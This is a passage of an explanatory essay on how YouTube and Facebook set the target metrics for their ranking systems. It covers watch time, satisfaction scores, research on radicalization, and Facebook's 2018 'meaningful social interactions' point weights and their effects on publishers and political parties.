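YouTube was also looking for a better target metric. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported in April that the company had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and posting comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. Total time is a broader measure of engagement than watch time, so YouTube was extending its old target while it looked for a replacement.

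The company had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time, although people familiar with the plans said the two metrics already influenced search results, adverts and creators' pay. YouTube would not comment on the metrics or say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, doubted that viewers' feedback could identify responsible videos, because extremists' audiences like what they watch. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. Viewers can also distort the numbers with dislikes, as in December 2018, when large numbers of users angry about YouTube's policies toward creators disliked the company's own review of the year.

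The valued watch time that Goodrow described in 2021 still depended on viewers' opinions. YouTube applied its own judgments about quality separately, by using evaluators and demoting videos.

### Engagement and satisfaction in one score

The ranking system now had to predict several kinds of response at once. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google's engineers did this for the suggestions that follow a video. The system predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, survey ratings and whether the user will dismiss the suggestion. It combines these predictions by "weighted multiplication", using weights that engineers set by hand.

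In its simplest form, such a score would be

score = engagementᵃ × satisfactionᵇ

where a and b are the weights. With a fixed at 1, suppose video A holds people for ten minutes and video B for six, but twice as many viewers would rate B highly.

| | Expected minutes | Chance of a high rating | Score with b = 0 | Score with b = 0.5 | Score with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
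| Video B | 6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Video B ranks above video A only when b exceeds about 0.74. At b = 0.5, A, the longer-watched video, still ranks first, yet YouTube could truthfully say that it ranked for satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers tune the weights for the best performance on both engagement and satisfaction, but when the two conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Paul Covington, who helped design the earlier watch-time model, said at a conference in 2017 that such choices were not up to the engineers: "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

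In the live test that Zhao and colleagues report, their best model raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and survey ratings by 3.07 percent. Its main innovation was to let the predictions draw on separate "expert" networks, since forcing unrelated predictions through the same network can make them worse. A bigger version of the old design had already raised ratings by 1.89 percent, so more than half of the best model's gain in ratings came from size alone. Because both metrics improved, the test doesn't show which one YouTube would protect if it had to choose.

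Zhao and colleagues also tried to weaken the loop in which a system learns from its own past choices. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so those videos look better in the logs than they are. They trained a small extra network to estimate how much of a click was due to position and left position out when they ranked new videos, and engagement rose by 0.24 percent.

### Whether recommendations led viewers to extreme videos

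In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She argued that it recommended more and more extreme videos to keep people engaged. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. In a "filter bubble", a system recommends videos similar to those the viewer has already watched. In a "rabbit hole", which is what Tufekci was describing, the recommendations also become more extreme over time.

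In an early test, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and tracked almost six million people who had commented on them. People who commented on milder but controversial channels were more likely to comment later on alt-right ones, and YouTube often recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones. The researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. The comments show that some people moved toward more extreme channels in the watch-time years, but not whether they did so because of the recommendations or sought out those channels themselves.

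In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured what people watched by following the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Three of those four years came before the demotion. People often reached radical videos through links on other websites, and those who watched them tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. On average, radical viewing did not increase over time or during long sessions.

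That study could have detected a general drift toward the far right under the old ranking system, and it found none. It would have been much less likely to detect an effect on a small minority. If recommendations had radicalized one person in 500, that would have been about 600 people in the panel, too few to move the average much. The researchers also saw only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they ignored.

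For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension between July and December 2020 that recorded what YouTube recommended and what they watched. Of those who did not already subscribe to an "alternative" or extremist channel, only 3 percent watched a video from one because YouTube had recommended it. Most of the viewing of these channels came from a few people who had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment, many of them in a survey two years earlier.

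Three percent of Americans on YouTube would still be several million people, although not all of them were watching extremists. The list of alternative channels included Joe Rogan's, which accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on such channels. The study began 18 months after the demotion, so it can't show what the old system did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may already have become radicalized by then.

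Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots (accounts controlled by software) to separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' own choices. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations.

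The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy far-right viewers. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the home page. This is good evidence that the system of 2021 and 2022 moderated what partisan viewers watched, but it is not direct evidence about the system before 2019. The method also takes a viewer's taste as given, so if years of recommendations had helped to form that taste, it would still be counted as the viewer's own preference.

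Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change what people think. They ran four experiments between 2021 and 2024 with 8,883 participants. Three of the experiments used a site that imitated YouTube. Participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some saw two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others saw three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. The fourth experiment showed some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

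People who saw slanted recommendations chose more videos from the favored side, but their opinions hardly changed. The largest of the few significant shifts was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's were at the time, so their results are relevant to the years before 2019, unlike the bot study's. However, people watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments could not have detected an effect that took months. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons.

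Haroon and colleagues were more critical in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022). They ran 100,000 bots and argued that YouTube steered those with right-wing watch histories toward ideologically extreme videos, although extremity rose only slightly from one recommendation to the next. The bot study suggests how both findings could be right, since recommendations can be slanted but still less so than what the viewer would have picked. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) says that research on the system after 2019 points to users' preferences as the main influence.

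This evidence makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations radicalized large numbers of people, even before 2019. They may still have affected a small number of vulnerable people in those years, and nobody can now run the bot experiment on the old system. The studies also measure only how viewers choose among existing videos. If watch-time ranking encouraged political creators to make angrier videos, as Bloomberg's sources believed, viewers who reached those videos through subscriptions or links would still count as following their own preferences.

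### What YouTube optimizes now

In 2021 Goodrow told Tubefilter that "after responsibility, the most important thing for the recommendation system is satisfaction". YouTube's Todd Beaupré said in 2025 that the company wants to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Click-through rate and watch time remain important, according to Search Engine Journal. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, disputes YouTube's account and says the evidence suggests that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Mozilla cites the 2019 paper by Google's engineers, but it shows only that engagement was one of two things they wanted to increase.

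A later paper is more informative. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched first beside playing videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. It looks for the ranking policy π that will

maximize J₁(π), subject to Jₖ(π) ≥ βₖ for every other objective k

J₁ is the total satisfaction users get from their watches over time, with later watches counting for less. The system must keep each of the other objectives, which the paper does not name, at or above a minimum level β. At least on paper, the target is now satisfaction, subject to those minimums.

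The system scores a recommendation by how much more satisfaction the user will get across all of YouTube by clicking on it than by leaving the page. When Wu and colleagues removed that comparison in a test, satisfaction from the suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. A team that measured only its own page would therefore have launched a version that lowered satisfaction across the site.

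J₁ gives more weight to satisfying viewing, which improves on counting all minutes equally and probably reduces the viewing that people regret. But J₁ is a sum, so someone who watches twice as many equally satisfying videos adds almost twice as much to it. It counts good outcomes only while people are watching YouTube, so a contented viewer's decision to stop for the night raises J₁ only if it leads to more satisfying viewing later.

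*YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported another correction on 1 October 2026. YouTube is changing the Shorts ranking to favour original videos and reduce the reach of clips copied from other creators "without adding anything of your own". Channels that mainly re-upload others' work will probably lose viewers. A copied clip can please a viewer as much as the original, so ranking by satisfaction alone would do little to demote it. YouTube presents the change as better for viewers, but it also protects the creators of new videos, whose interests viewer ratings don't measure.

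YouTube's leaders have changed the target more than their critics acknowledge, but it still rises as people watch more, and most of the leaders' control comes from constraints they have added on particular kinds of video. Some of these constraints came well before 2019. YouTube began keeping racy and violent videos out of its recommendations in 2011, and demoted tabloid videos in 2015. Misinformation is harder for software to recognize, which may explain some of the delay after Zunger's proposal. Yet once the leaders decided to act, the viewing they set out to reduce fell by 70 percent within a year, so they had allowed much of the earlier direction to continue.

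## Facebook's 2018 change to reward "meaningful social interactions"

While YouTube was working toward its billion hours a day, Facebook was turning its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the app, into another place to watch video. In June 2014 it began to consider whether people watched a video and for how long, as Welch and Zhang explained in *Showing Better Videos* (2014). A year later it also began to consider whether people turned on the sound or made the video full screen. By then, according to Facebook's *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* (2015), people who often watched videos were already seeing more of them, and higher in their feeds. People are less likely to finish long videos, so ranking by the percentage watched penalizes length, while ranking by watch time favors it. In January 2017 Facebook changed how it used that percentage, and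 longer videos that held people's attention were then likely to reach slightly more people, according to its *News Feed FYI* (2017).

People saw 3.6 times as much video in News Feed in 2014 as in 2013 (AdExchanger, *Facebook Confirms Big Uptick In News Feed Video*). By November 2015 they were watching eight billion videos a day, twice as many as in April (Griffith, *Facebook video is huge and growing like crazy*, 2015), and analysts kept asking about video on Facebook's earnings call. Some of this growth came from autoplay, so Facebook's total included videos that people had not chosen to start.

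In February 2017, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called video "a mega trend on the same order as mobile" and planned to extend a video tab from the US to the rest of the world, according to The Drum's *Facebook places focus on snackable content* (2017).

### The fall in posts and comments

Facebook users were writing less about themselves. Between mid-2014 and mid-2015, sharing of all kinds fell by 5.5 percent, but personal updates fell by 21 percent, according to figures from The Information cited in Engadget's *Facebook isn't so much about status updates anymore* (2016). In early 2016, personal posting was down another 15 percent from a year earlier. Business Insider's *People aren't sharing on Facebook like they used to* noted that only 39 percent of weekly users posted anything original in a given week. Facebook set up a team that tried to reverse the decline by reminding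 people of their old posts and ranking posts from their own profiles higher, but the decline continued.

Griffith (2016), in *Facebook Users Are Sharing Fewer Personal Updates and It's a Big Problem*, explained why a decline in personal posts threatened Facebook even though users were still spending more time on it. A rival could offer a better feed of news and viral videos but could not easily offer a cousin's baby photos. She attributed the decline to the growth of professional content, which made blurry snapshots look out of place, and to a shift from private to public posting, which made people careful about what distant relatives and old classmates might read.

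In 2017 comments, likes and reshares of other people's posts began to fall too. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, quotes a Facebook data scientist who later wrote that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams eventually decided that video and other professional content were probably part of the cause. That is plausible, since people aren't writing to friends while they watch clips. But the teams reached this conclusion after other explanations had failed, and Hagey and Horwitz report no test that confirmed it.

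*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 in which an employee suggested that the ranking itself discouraged personal posts. The employee argued that a good ranking system hides the posts of friends who don't interest you, so there is little downside to accepting a friend request. As a result, the employee believed, people collect hundreds of friends they hardly know and become reluctant to tell them anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, changing what the ranking rewarded would not necessarily bring personal posts back. The employee also wrote that use of Facebook "immediately drops" when the company turns the ranking off, so removing it was hardly an option either.

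### The motives for the change

Facebook's public case for change rested on research into well-being. In *Hard Questions*, a December post on the company's blog, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) distinguished passive use, such as scrolling and watching, from active exchange with other people. In one experiment, researchers asked some students to read Facebook for ten minutes and others to post or chat with friends there. By that evening, the readers were in a worse mood than the others. A study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University found that people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts on their profiles reported less loneliness and depression and more social support. The link was stronger for exchanges with close friends.

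This research supports a narrower change than the one Facebook made. Ginsberg and Burke wrote that broadcasting updates was not enough and that the benefit came from one-to-one exchanges. They also cited a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, so even active responses were not always a sign of well-being. None of the studies they described tested whether people feel better after a long argument in the comments on a news article.

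On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but thought the time would be more valuable. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) described this as the start of a series of changes to the site's design. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing interactions.

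Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, promised more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. News Feed would favour posts that people might want to discuss with their friends. His examples were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel tips, and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion". The last example left plenty of room for public content that people argued about. Mosseri also said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but publishers can draw comments with a divisive article without requesting them.

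On 31 January, Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day, which was some evidence that he was willing to accept a drop in use. Those figures imply a total of roughly a billion hours a day, as much as YouTube had reached in late 2016, and a cut of about two minutes for each daily user. Daily users in the US and Canada fell by 700,000 from the previous quarter, and the finance chief, David Wehner, said the changes had contributed. Facebook attributed the lost hours mainly to showing fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017 (Facebook, 2018), so they were not a result of the MSI ranking, which had only just begun.

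Zuckerberg also told investors why less time on Facebook need not reduce revenue. "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it," he said, according to the transcript of Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, but people who just come across a viral video are more likely to skip it if they see an ad. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) noted that he defended the change in both benevolent and commercial terms. He said less about the fall in comments and reshares.

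Inside the company, that decline was a main reason for the change. In the memos and training videos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, employees worried that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One employee told trainees that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn people into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

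That remark shows how an employee could sincerely hold both motives. If watching videos all evening makes people feel worse and use Facebook less, encouraging conversation solves both problems. The motives conflict only when an interaction keeps people coming back without doing them any good, as a quarrel may. In those cases, Facebook's choice of metric would determine which motive prevailed.

### How Facebook set the points

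Facebook's News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Metz described this process for CNN in 2021 in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had disclosed to Congress.

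Facebook also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of response. The points for each response therefore reflected how much it encouraged people to post again, as well as how much they valued it. This is the clearest sign that the fall in posting influenced the metric.

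In the first half of 2018, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction earned five, whether it was a heart or an angry face, as did a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz also give 30 points for an RSVP to an event, while Metz, quoting a note from December 2017, gives 15. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a reaction counted for more than a like because Facebook took it as a sign that the post had made a greater emotional impression.

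A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "Congratulations to you both" was too short, but "You have no idea what you're talking about" qualified. Reshares and messages could also qualify by including a photo or video. The rule filtered out the interactions that took the least effort, which is sensible if effort shows that someone cares, but people also put effort into insults.

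In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the US, India and Japan about a recent interaction. People described the meaningful ones as having an emotional, informational or practical effect on their lives. A ranking system can't observe most of these effects, so Facebook had to use signals it could count.

Facebook's own survey had already found that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the form of the interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends. Facebook nevertheless gave a reshare with a few added words as many points as a long comment. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about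 the content of posts or comments.

Facebook adjusted the points for an interaction according to how close the people were. It could multiply them by 0.5 for people who only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. This adjustment can affect how a family photo with many likes and one long comment ranks against a quarrelsome news post with fewer likes but a lot of argument.

| | Family photo | Quarrelsome news post |
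|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Reactions, at 5 points | 4 × 5 = 20 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| Significant comments, at 30 points | 1 × 30 = 30 | 8 × 30 = 240 |
| Total | 110 | 310 |
| Total if everyone is a stranger | 33 | 93 |

The photo drew 65 responses and the news post only 30, but the news post scores almost three times as much, with most of its points coming from eight comments. If friends respond to the photo and strangers to the news post, the adjustment for closeness puts the photo ahead, 110 points to 93. But if even a tenth of the news post's points come from friends, its total rises to about 115 and it ranks first again. The adjustment also leaves comments at full value when relatives are arguing with each other.

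### Counting interactions and predicting them

Those totals measure what people did after seeing a post. To rank posts, Facebook applied the same points to its predictions. In his reconstruction for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan concludes that Facebook calculated roughly this score for each user and post:

score = closeness × [(1 × chance of a like) + (5 × chance of a reaction) + (30 × chance of a significant comment) + …]

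Suppose a user has a 0.20 chance of liking the family photo, a 0.02 chance of reacting to it and a 0.005 chance of writing a significant comment. The photo scores (0.20 × 1) + (0.02 × 5) + (0.005 × 30) = 0.45. The news post, shared by an equally close friend, has chances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.77. It ranks above the photo even though the user will almost certainly not comment on it. For someone who rarely argues online and has a 0.001 chance of commenting, the news post scores only 0.20 and may well rank below the photo. If the post came directly from a publisher and the system multiplied its score by 0.3, its score for the first user would fall to 0.23, also below the photo's.

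Narayanan argues that a system built purely to maximize engagement would not need the closeness term, because a model that predicts each user's behaviour should already have learned whether that user responds more to friends than to brands. He thinks Facebook added the term to favour friends and family even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement. This is good evidence that Facebook's leaders meant at least part of what they said in public. But the closeness multiplier depends on who posts or responds, and it does not distinguish kind exchanges from hostile ones.

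The News Feed team used the points that people actually generated as its target metric. Any change that produced more long comments would therefore look like progress, even if annoyed people wrote them.

At a webinar in February 2018, Facebook told publishers that an exchange between two people would count for more than one between a person and a publisher's page, and that shares carried a high weight (Berke, 2018). Berke's notes from the webinar contain no numbers, but publishers could still work out that they should get people talking to one another.

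A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already ranked posts partly by likes, comments and shares. She said it had run three tests with different strengths of the new scale before the launch. These tests, like others on a sample of users, could not show how publishers and political parties would respond to the change.

### What happened in 2018

The change slowed what Hagey and Horwitz call a "free fall" in comments. In tests from August 2018, it also mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. A research note from November 2019, quoted by Metz, described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018 and listed increases in likes, comments, daily use and revenue. The change could have increased comments even while they declined overall. For example, if comments fell by 10 percent among users without the change and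 by 6 percent among users with it, the change raised comments by more than 4 percent, although both groups wrote fewer than before.

Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 note lists time spent looking at News Feed among the metrics that rose. People may have spent more time in News Feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or the two analyses may have compared different groups or periods. Neither article gives the size of the change. Zuckerberg's forecast was probably right for the platform as a whole, but it is far from certain that people spent less time in News Feed.

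Results also varied by country. By April 2018, the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. According to the 2019 note, Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that combined the two. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that people in some countries, such as Myanmar, use Facebook more as a news service than as a way to keep up with friends. Emphasizing friends' conversations might well make it less useful to them.

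Facebook brought passive video back in those countries because daily use was falling. Zuckerberg had presented such video as bad for people, and nothing in the reported documents suggests that it was better for people in India. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app, and that ranking public content was a better one. Facebook later moved much further toward public content with Reels, its short videos.

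Facebook appears to have shown people less from publishers, as it had promised, since publishers' traffic fell. In the first half of 2018, ABC News lost 12 percent of its traffic and Breitbart, a right-wing news site, lost 46 percent, according to Comscore figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. Some of those losses may have had other causes, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect them. There is less evidence that friends filled the space with their own posts. Facebook had wanted to revive original posting, but neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz reports that it recovered.

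Zuckerberg put well-being first among the change's aims, but it is the aim with the weakest evidence of success. Facebook's metric did not measure well-being, and the published accounts of the 2018 results do not estimate whether people became happier or less lonely. The nearest evidence is a series of surveys from that summer, in which many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Without the percentages or a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to MSI, but it conflicts with the aim of making people's time more valuable.

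According to one internal memo, posts from people's close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful, which supports giving closeness more weight. But Hagey and Horwitz concluded from the documents that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed the benefit of emphasizing close friends. By that autumn, publishers were telling Facebook that their most divisive posts were doing best.

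## How publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's change, and what Facebook repaired

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, made the best-known complaint in an email to a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. He wrote about a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that nearly all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticized BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. If half of the comments were long enough to earn 30 points each, that half counted as much as 240,000 likes, before any reduction for comments between strangers. BuzzFeed had trouble reaching people with its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", according to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz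 reviewed.

Peretti had an interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. Topix, a site known for its local forums, lost 53 percent. Those losses show how much publishers depended on Facebook, but not whether they changed what they made. Peretti's email is better evidence on that question, though it has limits. He relied on BuzzFeed's own numbers and his impressions of other publishers, and he described a pressure on his staff without counting how often they gave in to it. Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

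Publishers that still rely on Facebook remain vulnerable to changes in its ranking. A change in April 2026 "crushed" the reach of Digitalbox, the British owner of The Tab and Entertainment Daily (Ponsford, 2026, *Facebook algorithm change in April 'crushed' audience reach for Digitalbox*). The company is turning to creator videos, about 500 a month, to make up for lost visits to its websites (Rijo, 2026, *Meta feed change cut Digitalbox Facebook reach 75% in some cases*).

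### What political parties told Facebook

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that their posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". No other account ties a producer's behaviour to the ranking so directly. The managers were admitting to something unflattering, but they were also blaming Facebook for their own attacks.

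The Washington Post tried to check such claims with help from Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. His results only partly supported the claims (article reprinted in Stars and Stripes, 2021). After 2018, negative posts by Poland's main parties became more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018.

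Polish audiences, or the ranking that determined what they saw, rewarded attacks more than before, but the official pages of the two largest parties did not clearly post more of them. The party in the Facebook report may have been a smaller one. Parties may also have moved their attacks to unofficial pages, which Batorski did not count. He noted that Law and Justice kept its campaign rhetoric against LGBT "ideology" off its main account.

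Smaller parties described the same incentive, whether it hurt or helped them. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that "Facebook wants blood", and that without it her posts did not reach even most of Razem's own voters. She had tried groups and short videos instead, with little success. Tomasz Grabarczyk of the far-right Confederation also called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm", but his party benefited from it. Confederation won 7 percent of the vote a year after it was founded, and he attributed 70 percent of that result to Facebook. In an internal message quoted by Polskie Radio, a Facebook employee wrote that extremist parties in various countries were celebrating how the platform rewarded provocation.

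These accounts suggest that the ranking helped parties that already attacked their opponents and cost those that held back.

Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks brought the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 percent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This is weak evidence about the ranking's effect, because the period began before Facebook changed its ranking and the clashes would have made people angrier anyway. The parties' own account is better evidence, especially since Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

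### Outside measurements

*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) is the most direct outside test of the change's effect on parties. It compares responses to posts by local Republican and Democratic parties in the US on Facebook and Twitter between January 2016 and August 2021. In autumn 2018, Republican parties began to receive many more likes, comments and shares on Facebook. According to a summary by Miami University (2022), where two of the researchers worked, Facebook users shared Republican parties' posts 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019, twice the Democratic total, although the Democrats had posted more often.

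Nothing similar happened on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation. However, the rise came several months after Facebook announced its change, and Reuning said that nobody could establish the cause without seeing the ranking system. Meta called the finding "implausible" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. It argued that the change had reduced public content, including posts by parties, and that the trend matched a divisive election cycle. A reduction in public content does not explain why one party's public posts did so much better than the other's. The election cycle is a reasonable explanation for autumn 2018, but less so for the following spring. The study counted reactions to posts, so it does not show whether Republicans had started to write angrier ones.

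Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, looked at what pages published. They asked 1,115 Americans which public pages and groups they followed, took a random tenth of these, and had a language model label about 187 million posts as political or not. They used the trend before January 2018 to forecast what would have happened without the change. In the first year, the political share of posts was 15.5 percent higher than the forecast, and by the fourth year it was 22.1 percent higher. The number of political posts hardly differed from the forecast, so the share must have risen because pages and groups published fewer posts about everything else.

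Suppose 18 of every 100 posts were political, the average over the whole study. If the number of political posts stayed the same, their share would rise by 15.5 percent if the other posts fell from 82 to about 69.

Zaman and colleagues think Facebook filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data record what pages posted, not what Facebook showed. A simpler explanation is that pages about recipes or pets posted less once fewer people saw their posts, while political pages kept posting. That would fit Peretti's complaint, and it would mean producers adapted by posting less as well as by posting angrier content. The forecast can't rule out other reasons for pages to post less in 2018, such as publishers running short of money.

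### Downstream MSI

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, and in particular to a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI". When deciding whether to show someone a post, the system considered how that person might respond and also predicted how many comments and shares the post would get from people further along the chain if that person reshared it. A high downstream prediction moved the post up that person's feed.

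Facebook has not published the formula, but a simple model shows why this term could matter so much. In the model, each reshare puts a post in front of 100 new people, who are all equally likely to reshare it.

| | Family photo | Rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a viewer reshares it | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| New viewers per existing viewer | 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 | 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 |
| Total viewers for each person at the start | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 |

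People are less than twice as likely to reshare the rumour as the photo, but the rumour reaches five times as many viewers. A ranking system that counts the whole chain of reshares will strongly favour the rumour, even in the feed of someone who would rather see the photo. Real chains run out sooner, because friends have many friends in common, but posts that people are slightly more likely to reshare still gain a disproportionate advantage.

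False and hostile posts did well on this measure. Researchers at Facebook wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A false story can spread widely before anyone checks it, and a hostile one can start a new argument in each circle of friends it reaches. The closeness multiplier, which favoured friends over strangers, did not solve this because friends could reshare strangers' posts.

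Reshares also spread good journalism. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta removed reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds for three months. Material from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 percent and the share of political news by more than half, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The volunteers also knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, who helped lead the study, said trustworthy sources were more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones. Removing every reshare was therefore a crude remedy, and Facebook's staff proposed narrower ones.

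### The limit on repairs

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He wrote that political operatives and publishers were telling the company they relied more on negativity because the ranking favoured reshares. Facebook's data scientists later found in early tests that reducing the role of downstream MSI for posts about civic matters and health cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

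Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. Facebook was already applying it more widely in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an internal memo that April, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could "go broad" with it. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she added.

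This is the clearest evidence in the Facebook case that Zuckerberg knew about a harm and put the target metric ahead of repairing it. The memo is Stepanov's account of the meeting, and the word "material" allows for a small loss in MSI. But Zuckerberg had introduced MSI as a way to make people's time on Facebook more valuable, and two years later it had become a condition that any repair had to satisfy. If angry comments earned points, a change that reduced them would lower MSI, which would count against the change under the launch rule.

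Facebook described the change more favourably in public. A month after the memo, Meta's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) listed the 2018 change among the company's efforts to minimize "divisive news content". The change did reduce news overall, but when this was published, the company's own researchers had been warning for more than a year that the remaining news and politics were becoming more hostile.

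### The angry reaction

Facebook was also slow to change the weight of the angry emoji, but for a different reason. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs the changes from internal documents.

| Points for one click | Like | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
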